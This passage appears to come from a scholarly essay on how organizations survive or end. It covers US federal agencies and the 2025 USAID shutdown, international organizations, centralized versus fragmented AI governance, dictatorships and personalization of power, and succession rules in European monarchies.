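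According to Lewis, the functions of a closed agency almost always pass to another one. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, it eliminated four older narcotics agencies while increasing its commitment to policing drugs. So even if many agencies close, their goals can persist for a very long time.

### Agencies outside the president's control

Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, asked whether agencies last longer when Congress has limited the president's control over them. Congress can do this by creating the agency through statute, excluding it from the president's power to reorganize the government, or letting it bypass budget review by the president's staff. It can also give the agency's leaders fixed terms or require that they not all come from one party.

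All five protections were associated with longer agency lifespans. An agency that bypassed budget review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20% for other agencies. The chance was about 35% for agencies with fixed terms and 25% for those without, but this evidence is weak because the estimate would not pass the usual test of statistical significance. Agencies with party-balance rules were more than twice as likely to last fifty years as those without. Exclusion from reorganization had the largest estimated effect, but its size is very uncertain because only one of the excluded agencies ended.

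Protected agencies might last longer simply because they are harder to close, but Lewis thinks the protections also make Congress less inclined to close them. A president who controls an agency will pull its policies towards his own views, and his successor may pull them back. The views of the median member of Congress, the one in the ideological middle, change much more slowly. An agency that presidents cannot easily steer should therefore stay closer to what Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close it.

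Fixed terms and party-balance rules help separate these explanations, because neither makes it legally harder to abolish an agency. Agencies with these rules still lasted longer after Lewis adjusted for the other protections, which we would not expect if legal difficulty were all that mattered. This is decent indirect evidence for Lewis's mechanism. He could not test it directly, because nobody has a measure of policy that works for agencies as different as a banking regulator and a science bureau. Some kinds of work may also attract both protective rules and loyal supporters. Regulatory agencies, for instance, had about a 48% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25% for other agencies. Lewis adjusted for the type of work, but only in broad categories.

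Agencies tended to last longer when they were free from control by the head of the government, and also when they had a single head of their own. Other things being equal, agencies run by a board or commission died sooner. Lewis suggests that commissions are easier targets because critics see them as slow and inefficient. His estimates imply that a commission without other protections lasts about half as long as a similar agency under one administrator, while a commission with fixed terms and party balance lasts about two and a half times as long.

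Boin and colleagues found a more complicated pattern among the New Deal organizations. Having a board raised the risk of death at first and lowered it only after about six and a half years. Organizations outside any larger bureaucracy were also at higher risk at first, and at lower risk after about five and a half years. Perhaps a young agency needs a patron more than independence until the patron has gone. The sample is small and unusual, but this explanation fits Kuipers and colleagues' finding that young agencies were especially vulnerable once the president who created them had left office.

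The main danger of depending on one controller is that a successor may close what a predecessor created. In Lewis's 2002 analysis, an agency's hazard of closure was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. The hazard about doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency. In Britain, a single minister often has the decisive say. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers closed agencies that previous ministers had created. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

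Agencies also end without a change in the party in power, however. Of the 74 independent agencies that ended in the study by Kuipers and colleagues, 60% did so under a president of the same party as their creator. Roosevelt and Truman created many of these agencies and closed them in the 1930s and 1940s. Democrats in control of both branches also closed 83% of the New Deal bodies that ended. Leaders who can create an agency for an emergency can also close it when the emergency is over.

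The study of independent agencies also tested the theory of structural inertia. Changes to an agency's mission, a core feature in that theory, had no significant effect on its survival. The risk of termination did vary with the number of agencies, falling as that number rose to 64 and then increasing. Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, attribute this to competition for money and political support, the same process that organizational ecologists describe among restaurants or newspapers.

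### The closure of USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, is a hard test of the idea that a statute protects an agency. President Kennedy created it by executive order in 1961. In 1998 Congress passed a law that merged two other foreign affairs agencies into the State Department but recognized USAID as a separate agency. USAID survived a serious effort to eliminate it in 2001. By 2025 it was 63 years old, well past the age at which agencies are most at risk of being eliminated.

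USAID had little other protection. It was run by a single administrator, whom the president could fire at any time, and it had no party-balance rule or exemption from budget review. In January 2025 President Trump froze most foreign aid. In early February Secretary of State Marco Rubio took over as acting head, while a White House team under Elon Musk shut staff out of the agency's systems and headquarters. Rubio announced in March that he was cancelling 83% of its programs and moving the rest to the State Department, and USAID stopped running foreign aid on July 1.

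Congress had passed no law abolishing USAID when the Trump administration began shutting it down in 2025. A federal judge ruled in March that the shutdown probably violated the Constitution, in part because the decision belonged to Congress, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. In July Congress agreed to cancel about $8 billion in foreign aid that it had already approved, which ratified much of the cut without a vote on the agency itself.

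The legal entity, some of the programs, and the government's power to give aid survived, but most of the staff lost their jobs. By any sensible definition the organization died, though a researcher who counted it as dead only if Congress abolished it would have to record it as alive.

The case fits Lewis's view that control by one person is dangerous for an agency when that person changes. It also shows a weakness in Lewis's argument that a statute makes an agency harder to close because committees, both chambers and the president must agree to end it. A president who can replace the head, dismiss the staff and stop the payments doesn't need to abolish the agency. The president's party also controlled both chambers, which Lewis found to be a dangerous time for agencies. USAID had survived other such periods, so this alone can't explain the closure. In 2025, unlike in those periods, the president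 was willing to act first and leave it to others to stop him.

### Who can fire the commissioners

An agency whose leaders the president cannot fire without good cause should be harder to empty in this way. That protection rests on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that allowed Congress to grant it to members of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court narrowed that decision by striking down similar protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, largely because the law had put so much power in one person whom the president could not control. Commissions kept their protection for the time being.

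In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Court let the president keep members of two labor boards out of office while their lawsuits continued, though it suggested that the Federal Reserve was a special case. In July it did the same for three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, one of the agencies Lewis had classed as insulated. It then agreed to consider whether to overrule the 1935 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

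The power to fire commissioners does not include the power to close a commission, and a president who controls an agency may well prefer to keep it. But Lewis's estimates suggest that commissions last because of the rules that protect their members. If those rules lost their force, commissions would answer to the president, and agencies that do so last about half as long as usual. This is an extrapolation, because his data come from a period when the courts mostly upheld such rules.

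### International organizations

Member states create an international organization by treaty, and they can dissolve it, let the treaty expire or leave. No higher government can close it. Because ending such an organization takes so much agreement, one would expect it to last almost indefinitely.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, used organizational ecology to study the whole population of these organizations from 1815 to 2015, including largely forgotten ones. Of 561 organizations, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist. Some dissolved formally, and others collapsed when their members went to war. Her later article, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies external shocks as a leading cause. The 39% is not directly comparable to the 59% for American agencies, because the organizations were tracked for very different lengths of time.

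Organizations with a large and varied membership were more likely to survive, which does not fit easily with the view that unity of purpose keeps an institution going. A body with 150 members can lose several and continue, but losing even one may end a body with four. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also found that states often created a new organization when they could have reformed an old one. In such cases, states keep pursuing the goal after the old organization ends, as they did with the narcotics agencies.

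Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra, in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (2021), analyzed the survival of 150 international organizations between 1815 and 2014. The only significant predictor of an organization's death was the size of its secretariat, the permanent central staff. Organizations with large staffs were more likely to survive. Flexibility clauses, which states include in founding treaties to help an organization cope with shocks, made no difference.

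A large staff can argue for its organization, find it new work and keep it running while governments disagree. Like Michels's party officials, staff members have a stake in their organization's survival. The causation could also run the other way, because states presumably pay for large staffs in the organizations they value. *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that major organizations dissolve at much lower rates than minor ones, and that only 21 major ones have dissolved since 1815.

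A strong central staff is different from control by one member state. The Warsaw Pact and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's military alliance and economic organization, both dissolved in 1991, soon after Moscow lost control of Eastern Europe. They had depended on one government much as a small firm depends on its founder, so *q* in the earlier formula was close to 1.

Yet losing a dominant member isn't always fatal. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organization's risk of death rises with the share of members who leave, but that the withdrawal of a regional hegemon, the most powerful state in its region, is associated with survival. Many of these states later return, often after reforms. This suggests that most organizations depend less on their strongest member than Comecon did. It doesn't show that they are safe without that member, because a powerful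 state may leave as a bargaining move, and it has little reason to bargain with an organization that is about to collapse.

Counting survivors also makes international organizations look more effective than they are. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) found that only about half of the international economic organizations she examined were functioning. The rest were dead or were "zombies", which exist on paper but make little or no progress towards their goals. Governments can leave such an organization in place more easily than they can agree to dissolve it. Gray found that organizations were more likely to be functioning if they could attract talented staff and had some freedom to make policy. This makes the finding on secretariats more believable, because capable staff seem to help an organization work as well as persist.

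### One body for AI, or many

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares governing AI through a single global institution with governing it through a patchwork of smaller ones. The paper uses "centralization" to mean how far one institution covers an issue, which is separate from who makes decisions inside it. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) is central to trade, but its members normally decide by consensus.

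One argument for a central body is that it would have more influence. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. Another is that it would save governments and campaigners the cost of sending experts to dozens of meetings. The argument against a central body is that it would be slow to set up and brittle afterwards. For example, under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, 19 countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree on a 26% tariff cut, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months for 125 parties to agree on a 38% cut.

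The evidence for slowness is good, but it is about the number of parties. A central body with ten members might form quickly, while a patchwork in which every forum has 150 members would not. Brittleness is harder to assess, because Cihon and colleagues use the word for several problems. One is that a company or government that wants to capture the rules has only one place to lobby under a central body, although Cihon and colleagues concede that powerful actors can also afford to send people to every forum in a patchwork. Another is that a central body may fail to adapt, as when the International Labour Organization struggled to reform its procedures in the 1990s. A third is that the body "might break before it bends", and the whole system of rules would collapse with it.

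The record gives little reason to fear that a global AI body would collapse. It would probably be a major organization with many members and a large staff, and such organizations seldom die. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, still exists. The greater danger, which Cihon and colleagues mention more briefly, is that an ineffective institution survives and blocks better ones. Gray's zombie organizations show that ineffective institutions commonly survive, although states often found new organizations, which suggests that an old one doesn't always block them.

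Their argument for a patchwork is that it would end only if all its parts failed. If each of five bodies has a 2% chance of ending each year, a given body has about a 33% chance of ending within 20 years. The chance that all five end in that time is only 0.4% if the risks are independent. But war and other outside shocks can hit all of them together, so the true figure would be higher. And if the patchwork lost the three bodies that covered military AI, cybercrime and safety testing, it would survive only in a technical sense.

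Cihon and colleagues think brittleness depends mostly on design, and they recommend periodic renegotiation and sunset clauses, which close an institution on a set date unless its members renew it. These may be good ways to get rid of a body that no longer works, but the evidence that they help a useful one last is poor. In Debre and Dijkstra's study, flexibility clauses did not help international organizations survive. Independent American agencies with sunset clauses were more likely to end, but such clauses had no clear effect on the survival of the New Deal organizations.

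## Dictatorships since 1946

No higher authority can close a dictatorship the way a minister can close an agency, but dictators do lose power to coups, uprisings, insurgents, foreign armies and occasionally voters. Many try to protect themselves by taking decision-making power away from others, which often seems to keep them in office longer. Whether it also helps their governments outlive them depends a good deal on who shared power with them before they centralized it.

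### Leaders, regimes and spells

Much of the evidence comes from a list of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. Geddes, Wright and Frantz explain in *New Data Set* how they compiled it. The published version of that paper is *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014).

A regime here means the basic rules, written or unwritten, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences the choice of leaders and policy. A regime ends when an opponent wins an election and takes office, when a different group seizes power, or when the rulers change the rules so much that leaders come from a different group. If officers from one ethnic group overthrow a junta (a ruling council of officers) dominated by another, a new regime has begun, even though generals govern throughout.

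In Iran, two shahs, father and son, ruled from 1925 until the revolution of 1979. The clerics who took over arrested most of the old elite still in the country, and by 2010 they had had two supreme leaders, Ruhollah Khomeini and Ali Khamenei. Iran remained an autocracy from 1925 to 2010, even though three leaders left office and one regime ended during that time.

These three measures give very different estimates of how durable dictatorship is. A dictator lasts about seven years on average before someone ousts him, half the average for a regime. The median spell of autocracy is 23 or 28 years, depending on how one measures democracy. Confusing these measures has led to mistakes. *Democracy and Development*, by Adam Przeworski and his coauthors, concluded that economic crises do not destabilize dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues point out that, because it measured spells, it showed only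 that crises do not bring democracy. Data on spells do not record when a crisis replaces one dictatorship with another.

Geddes and colleagues sort most regimes into four types according to who controls policy, appointments and the security forces: a ruling party, a royal family, the officer corps, or one man. They call the last type personalist, whether or not the man is a soldier. They count a regime as military only if other officers can restrain the ruler, so Idi Amin's Uganda counts as personalist. In these data, military rule is therefore less centralized than personalist rule by a soldier.

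### How often each type falls

| Type of regime | Leaders ousted per year | Regimes ending per year | Highest possible *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy | About 5% | About 2% | 40% |
| Dominant party | Slightly more than in monarchies | Well below the leader rate | Similar to monarchies |
| Personalist | Close to the regime rate | Close to the leader rate | Near 100% |
| Military | 16–20% | About 13% | 65–81% |

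Geddes and colleagues describe the dominant-party rates mostly in words. The gap between leaders and regimes is even wider there than in monarchies.

The last column gives the highest possible value of *q*, the chance that a leader's exit ends the regime. In the formula *h = a + d × q*, *a* cannot be negative, so *q* can be at most the regime rate (*h*) divided by the leader rate (*d*). For monarchies that is 2 divided by 5, or 40%.

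The true values are probably lower, because a collapse that also removes the leader counts in both columns. The ouster rates also exclude natural deaths and foreign invasions, so they roughly measure the domestic risk of ouster for a ruler who never aged. Many kings die naturally while on the throne, and an heir usually succeeds them under fixed rules of inheritance. If such deaths added three percentage points a year to *d* and never ended a monarchy, the ceiling on *q* would fall from 40% to 25%.

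For personalist regimes the two rates are nearly equal, so these regimes seem to end with their leader, but this is partly a result of the definitions. A regime ends when the ruling group changes, and where that group is one man and the people he picked, removing him often removes the group. The group can survive him, though. For example, Geddes and colleagues count Haiti under the Duvaliers, father and then son, as a single regime.

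The countries being compared also differ in many other ways. One man may come to dominate because the country never had a strong party or a professional army, and a regime in such a country might be fragile under any form of leadership. The figures for monarchies are based on only 19 cases, of which 12 collapsed during the period and seven were still in power at the end.

Even so, in these figures a regime's lifespan does not simply rise or fall with centralization. Military and personalist regimes combined have a median life of eight years, whereas dominant-party regimes and monarchies last about as long as a typical spell of autocracy. A constant hazard of 13% would give military regimes a median of only about five years, so personalist regimes probably last somewhat longer than military ones. Rule by one unchecked leader therefore seems to last longer than rule by a group of officers,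 but not longer than rule by a party.

### Personalization in juntas and in ruling parties

Giving a regime one label for its entire life hides changes within it. The political scientist Milan Svolik objected that such labels make it very hard to tell when a party or military dictatorship has become a personalist one. Many researchers now study personalization instead, in which a leader gains power at the expense of the group that supports him. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026), introducing a special issue of the journal *Democratization*, argue that personalization is gradual and need not end in full personalist rule.

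In *Personalism in Dictatorships*, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda describe a widely used measure of personalism. Coders check each country in each year for eight signs. Four concern civilian power: the leader has founded a new party, chooses the members of its executive committee, reduces that committee to a rubber stamp, or makes public office depend on loyalty to him. The other four concern force: he controls the security services himself, promotes loyal officers, jails or kills other officers without a fair trial, or creates a new armed unit that answers to him. A statistical model combines the coders' findings into a score between 0 and 1.

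The effect of personalization on a regime's survival depends on who put the leader in power. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) report in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that regimes led by the military do not last as long as civilian ones. They also report that personalization makes military-led regimes last longer and party-led regimes end sooner.

A plausible reason is that officers can go back to their military careers. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, recounts an earlier argument by Geddes that many generals see their time in government as temporary and care most about keeping the army united. When governing starts to divide them, they can return to the barracks. Once one general controls promotions and the secret police, his colleagues can no longer make that decision, and he has strong reasons not to leave. Of the personalist dictators who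 lost power, 69% ended up in exile, in prison or dead, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes.

Unlike soldiers, members of a ruling party have no barracks to return to, and in Geddes's account every faction does better if the party stays united than if it splits. Party rule therefore has little instability for a leader's personal control to reduce. A ruling party can also replace its leader without giving up power. When the leader fills its executive committee with people who owe everything to him, the party loses its ability to choose a successor, or to remove him if he governs badly.

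The formula makes the difference easier to see. Apart from the 13% for the collegial junta, the numbers here are invented.

| | *a* | *d* | *q* | *h* | Regime's median life | Leader's median tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junta, collegial | 5% | 18% | 45% | 13.1% | 5 years | 3 years |
| Junta, personalized | 4% | 8% | 70% | 9.6% | 7 years | 8 years |
| Party, collegial | 1.5% | 8% | 15% | 2.7% | 25 years | 8 years |
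| Party, personalized | 1.5% | 6% | 60% | 5.1% | 13 years | 11 years |

Both leaders gain from personalization. The junta also gains, because its leaders lost power so often that a large cut in *d* outweighs the rise in *q*. The party loses about half its expected life, because its leaders were already fairly secure and their departures had done it little harm.

Geddes and colleagues also found in 2018 that the death of a dictator who has concentrated great power in himself is especially likely to cause a crisis for the regime. Like the deaths of company founders, this is cleaner evidence about *q* than the ouster rates. A regime can survive such a crisis, though, and if its ruling party still works, it can survive even the leader's assassination. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, hoping to end his regime, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from the ruling party's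 inner circle, quickly took his place, and the regime continued under the same rules.

Personalization also changes how regimes end. Juntas usually negotiate their exit, while personalized dictatorships often fight to the end. In the earlier data, force played a part in more than 80% of the falls of personalist regimes and more than 60% of those of dominant-party regimes, while military regimes more often left without it. A personalist ruler has little to gain from an agreement, because his regime seldom contains a party or professional army that will outlast it and could enforce a promise of immunity. Even when democracy followed, only 36% of personalist leaders escaped exile, prison and death, compared with 80% of leaders of party regimes. Some personalized dictatorships may therefore last longer than they otherwise would because giving up power is too dangerous for the ruler.

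### Why a dictator might share power

If personalization shortens the life of party regimes, sharing power should lengthen it. But nobody can make a dictator keep a promise to share power with his allies. Magaloni models this problem as a game between a dictator and a potential rival inside his government. The rival first decides whether to build a conspiracy, the dictator then decides whether to offer him a concession, and finally the rival decides whether to rebel.

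Suppose that holding office is worth 100. A conspiracy costs the rival 5 to build and gives him control of assets worth 10 even if he never rebels. Rebelling costs another 10 and succeeds 30% of the time. A loyal rival is harmless, so the dictator gives him nothing. A rival who conspires but does not rebel gains 5, and one who rebels can expect 30 − 5 − 10 = 15. A bribe does not help, because a rival this strong will take it and rebel anyway. The rival therefore conspires and rebels, because the dictator gives him nothing for staying loyal.

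A ruling party can make loyalty worth more than rebellion if the party, and not the dictator, controls promotions. Suppose rebelling is worth 15 to a party member, and staying loyal gives him an even chance of a career worth 40. Loyalty is then worth 20, so he stays loyal. But if he thinks the party has only an even chance of surviving long enough to promote him, loyalty is worth 10 and he rebels. The party therefore makes the regime durable only if its members already expect the party to last.

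Magaloni's analysis of autocracies between 1950 and 2000 found that party regimes outlasted military ones, which fits the theory. It also found that regimes that allowed only one party lasted longer than those that held regular multiparty elections, presumably because a ruling party can lose such elections. This fits the theory less well, since she argues that these elections strengthen a ruling party against its own dictator, which should make his promises more credible.

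Svolik puts more weight on force. In his account, members of the ruling group hold a dictator to the bargain through their power to remove him, and they may stage a coup if they suspect he is strengthening himself at their expense. A committee whose members lack that power can meet regularly without restraining him.

Meng reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87% of the time and a legislature 85% of the time, yet 44% of leadership changes in autocracies were not peaceful. Such common institutions cannot explain why some dictatorships last and others don't. Meng argues that the useful ones are term limits, constitutional rules naming a successor, and deputies and defence ministers who keep their posts long enough to build a following. These arrangements work because they put the leader in danger. A deputy with a following,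 for example, gives discontented members of the elite someone to unite behind.

Her main example compares two African states that looked alike at independence. Tanzania and Guinea each had a founding president, a single socialist party, regular elections and a legislature that met on schedule. Under Julius Nyerere, Tanzania adopted term limits and made the vice president the designated successor, and his cabinet shared power in practice. Under Ahmed Sékou Touré, Guinea had no clear rule of succession. Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. Nyerere retired in 1985 and handed power to a successor he had picked, and the same party still governs. Touré died during emergency heart surgery in 1984. The army seized power before anyone had settled the succession, then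 disbanded the party, dissolved the legislature and abolished the constitution.

The comparison is a little unfair to Guinea, because Touré died suddenly in office, while Nyerere chose when to leave. Companies also seem to cope much better with a planned succession than with a leader's sudden death. Nobody knows whether Tanzania's rules would have held if Nyerere had died in office in 1970.

A more general objection is that regimes may adopt institutions only when they are already secure. A president who thinks his army chief is plotting can't risk appointing a strong deputy. Power-sharing would then be correlated with regime survival without causing it. Meng argues, however, that strong leaders are the ones who avoid constraints. Founding presidents with a large popular following, and men who took power in a coup and control the soldiers, have little need to concede anything, though Nyerere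 was an exception. If weak leaders are the ones who share power, this should bias the results against finding that power-sharing helps regimes survive.

This answer is only partly convincing, because a weak leader does not necessarily mean a weak regime. A leader may be weak because the people around him are numerous, well organized and hard to dismiss, and they might hold the regime together regardless of the constitution. The theories are probably right about the mechanism, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

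Mexico is the clearest case of a regime that did not depend on keeping the same leader. One party governed the country from 1929 until it lost the 2000 presidential election. Under its rules, each president served a single six-year term and could choose his successor. One president in six years is a *d* of about 17%, as high as the rate at which military rulers fall. But the departures were routine, *q* was close to zero, and the regime lasted 71 years. Mobutu Sese Seko in Congo and Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic each held power for around three decades, but neither regime outlived its ruler.

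### Failed coups and deadlier plots

Personalization may affect whether a regime survives or collapses, but threats to a regime can also cause personalization. In Libya, Muammar Gaddafi first governed as chairman of a council of twelve officers who had taken power with him in 1969. In 1975 some council members and other officers tried and failed to overthrow him. He cut the council to five, abolished it in 1977, and filled sensitive security posts with members of his tribe and later his family. He then ruled with few restraints until 2011.

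Escribà-Folch and Timoneda explain why failed coups have this effect. An attempt alerts the dictator to enemies inside his own government, which gives him a motive to act. Its failure also weakens, for a while, the threat that kept him in check, so he can take powers that his colleagues would normally have fought him over. Such opportunities are common. Meng counts 235 failed coups and 236 successful ones in dictatorships between 1950 and 2014.

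Libya's collegial government lasted about six years and its personalized one more than thirty, but comparing the two may overstate the effect of personalization. The failed coup had also exposed Gaddafi's most dangerous rivals and shown that enough of the army would fight for him, so he might have lasted a long time even without gathering more power. Such a comparison can also understate the effect, if the dictator of a shaky regime survives a coup, gathers power and still falls.

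Time in office causes a similar problem. The average personalism score rises quickly in a leader's first years and levels off after about twenty. These averages alone can't show how much of long-serving leaders' power kept them in office and how much they acquired because they were still there. Dictators last just under nine years on average, with a median of five, and those who reach twenty have had far longer to gather power than those who fell early.

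Personalization also changes how a dictator's opponents try to remove him. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics* summarizes a 2022 article by John Chin and colleagues that covers all autocracies from 1946 to 2010. Where the leader has little personal power, elites tend to replace him in an insider coup, which leaves the rest of the regime in place. As he gains power, replacing only the leader becomes harder, and they turn to coups that bring down the whole regime. When his power is greatest, even those coups are too risky to organize, and his opponents rely more on assassination, which needs fewer people.

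This may be the best explanation of why *d* falls as *q* rises. An insider coup removes the leader but leaves the regime in place, so *q* for that exit is zero, while for a regime-change coup it is one. A leader who makes insider coups impossible therefore removes the exit that was safest for his regime. Fewer plots may succeed, but those that do are more likely to end the regime.

The outcome is different when the threat is mass protest. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* argues that protest is less likely where the dictator personally controls the security forces, that those forces are more likely to repress any protest that occurs, and that uprisings are less likely to lead to democracy. Here personalization lowers *a*. This is consistent with the pattern that personalization makes military-led regimes last longer, though loyal troops would presumably help a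 ruling party too.

### Slower growth under personal rule

A regime may also fall because its economy fails, and economies have grown more slowly under personalist regimes. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compared growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.31% in institutionalized autocracies (those where a party, an army or other body limits the leader) and 1.37% in personalist ones. A gap of one percentage point a year makes a 64% difference in income after fifty years.

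Raw averages could reflect the kinds of countries that end up with personalist rulers, so Blattman and colleagues compared each country with itself as its regime changed. They allowed for worldwide good and bad years, and adjusted for income in the previous four years because regimes often change during a slump. Their model separately measured the gap between democracies and institutionalized autocracies and the extra loss under personalist rule. They repeated this with eight classifications of autocracy, six measures of personalism and eight sets of income data. The growth of institutionalized autocracies was statistically indistinguishable from that of democracies. Where autocracy did seem to harm growth, the harm was concentrated in personalist regimes.

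Before separating the two kinds of autocracy, Blattman and colleagues found a significant loss from autocracy in general with five of the eight classifications, but no significant loss with the one by Geddes and colleagues. So the study shows which kind of autocracy does the damage, if there is any, but is less decisive about whether there is any. Reading the results as cause and effect also requires assuming that nothing affected both the regime and the economy apart from past income and the other factors the study adjusted for. Blattman and colleagues say that such claims need caution.

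They attribute the slower growth to lower productivity and to some mix of weak private investment, poor public services and conflict. Investors hold back when no legislature or party can stop the ruler from seizing a factory. A ruler who depends on a few supporters can pay them off directly instead of building schools. Like other heads of centralized bodies, he may also hear too little bad news and choose subordinates for loyalty over competence.

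Slow growth probably raises *a*, since a poorer ruler has less to spend on soldiers and supporters. Fragility may also slow growth, because a dictator who expects to fall soon has a strong reason to take what he can now. In either case, a ruler can stay in office for decades while his country gets poorer, as Mobutu did.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In early 2026, foreign forces removed two long-established rulers within two months. Geddes and colleagues exclude removals by invasion from their ouster rates, but these cases are still informative about *q* because their timing depends more on the attacker than on any split inside the regime. In both countries, the successor came from the old ruling group.

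An American and Israeli airstrike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, on February 28. About a week later, the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics with the power to choose his successor, named his son Mojtaba. State television said the selection went on even after bombs hit the assembly's offices and killed several of its staff, in an announcement reproduced in *Irán elige a Mojtaba Jamenei como nuevo líder supremo* (Miguel, 2026). President Trump had called Mojtaba unacceptable. The Jerusalem Post's *Heidari* reports that an Iranian official later denied that Khamenei had recommended his son.

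Iran therefore had a body with recognized authority to name a new leader, which Guinea lacked in 1984. It is much less clear that the new leader rules. He had never held a government post, and Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei* counted only a dozen written messages from him by June. In July he had still not appeared in public, and *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported that he had not even sent a message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures as making the decisions. In *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026), former Iranian and Israeli intelligence officials say that the Revolutionary Guards, the regime's own military force, may now dominate.

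He still held the title in early December. In *Why Tehran Is Suddenly Building Mojtaba Khamenei's Religious Credentials*, Oghbai (2026), who writes for an exiled opposition group that wants the regime gone, says the clergy are still working to establish his standing. If these accounts are right, the regime survived the loss of its leader partly by becoming less centralized. But nine months is a short time, and an outside attack may temporarily hold a divided elite together.

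In Venezuela, American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 and took him to New York for trial. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. The constitution lets a vice president stand in for an absent president for 90 days, and the legislature can extend this by another 90. MercoPress reported in *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) that the 180 days would run out on July 3 with no clear plan for what came next. She was still acting president at the end of October.

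Rodríguez has used the time to put her own appointees in government. Fermín (2026), in *A seis meses de la extracción*, counted more than 50 appointments of ministers, deputy ministers and other officials in six months. Policy has also changed. Europa Press reported in *Delcy Rodríguez ve la captura de Maduro como un "punto de inflexión"* (2026) that she called Maduro's capture a turning point and welcomed the return of diplomatic relations with Washington. In October she ordered a review of state property that the government might privatize or return to its former owners.

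Whether Maduro's regime survived depends on which part of the definition one applies. When a successor comes from the same inner circle, the regime normally continues under a new leader. But a regime also ends if a different group starts deciding major policy, and Fermín calls the new order a *rodrigato tutelado*, or Rodríguez's rule under supervision. If the United States now has the final say on oil or foreign policy, a strict coder could say the regime ended in January, even though many of the same people remain in office.

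If an opponent wins an election and takes office, Venezuela's regime will have ended by anyone's definition, but researchers will still have to decide whether it outlasted Maduro's rule. Xinhua's *Venezuela's acting president says "revamped" electoral body to organize future elections* (2026) reports that Rodríguez has promised to hold all the votes the constitution requires. In November, Runrun.es' *«Nunca he deseado participar en elecciones» y otras revelaciones de Delcy Rodríguez* (2026) quoted her as telling *The New Yorker* that she had never wanted to take part in an election.

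## Monarchies and early states

Modern monarchies fall less often than most other dictatorships, possibly because everyone knows who will rule next. With only 19 cases since 1946, it is hard to tell whether the succession rule is the reason. Europe between 1000 and 1800 provides a much larger sample, in which monarchs all ruled for life but came to the throne under different rules.

### Heirs who can afford to wait

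In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) followed 961 monarchs in 42 European states and compared three succession rules. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits. Under agnatic seniority, which was common in Slavic countries, the ruler's eldest brother comes before any of the ruler's sons. In an elective monarchy, the nobles choose the monarch, usually from the royal family. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him, forced him to abdicate or killed him in a civil war.

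| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Share deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Depositions per year of rule | 0.7% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |

The yearly rates are the share of monarchs deposed divided by the average length of reign. By this measure, a monarch under primogeniture faced about a fifth of an elected monarch's yearly risk of being deposed.

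A king without an heir has trouble keeping his nobles loyal as he ages, because whoever wins the struggle after his death may owe them nothing. If he names an heir, the nobles can plan for that person's rule, but the heir has a motive to take the throne early. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that inheritance by the eldest son eases both problems, because a son is young enough to wait.

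Suppose that everyone lives to 65, that a coup succeeds half the time, and that a failed plotter gets nothing. The king is 45. His son is 20, so if he waits he will reign from 40 to 65, which is 25 years. A coup today would give him an even chance of reigning for 45 years, an average of 22.5, so he waits. The king's brother is 42. If he is next in line and waits, he will reign for three years. He rebels because a coup offers an even chance of 23 years, an average of 11.5.

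The nobles reason much like the party members in Magaloni's model of dictatorship, who stay loyal because they expect the party to last long enough to promote them. A duke who serves the king well can likewise expect the king's son to remember his service.

The figures for agnatic seniority support this account. That rule also identifies the heir in advance, but the heir is a brother of about the monarch's own age. Monarchs under it were the least safe of all, less safe even than elected monarchs, who had no official heir. So a known heir makes a monarch safer only if he is young enough to wait for the throne.

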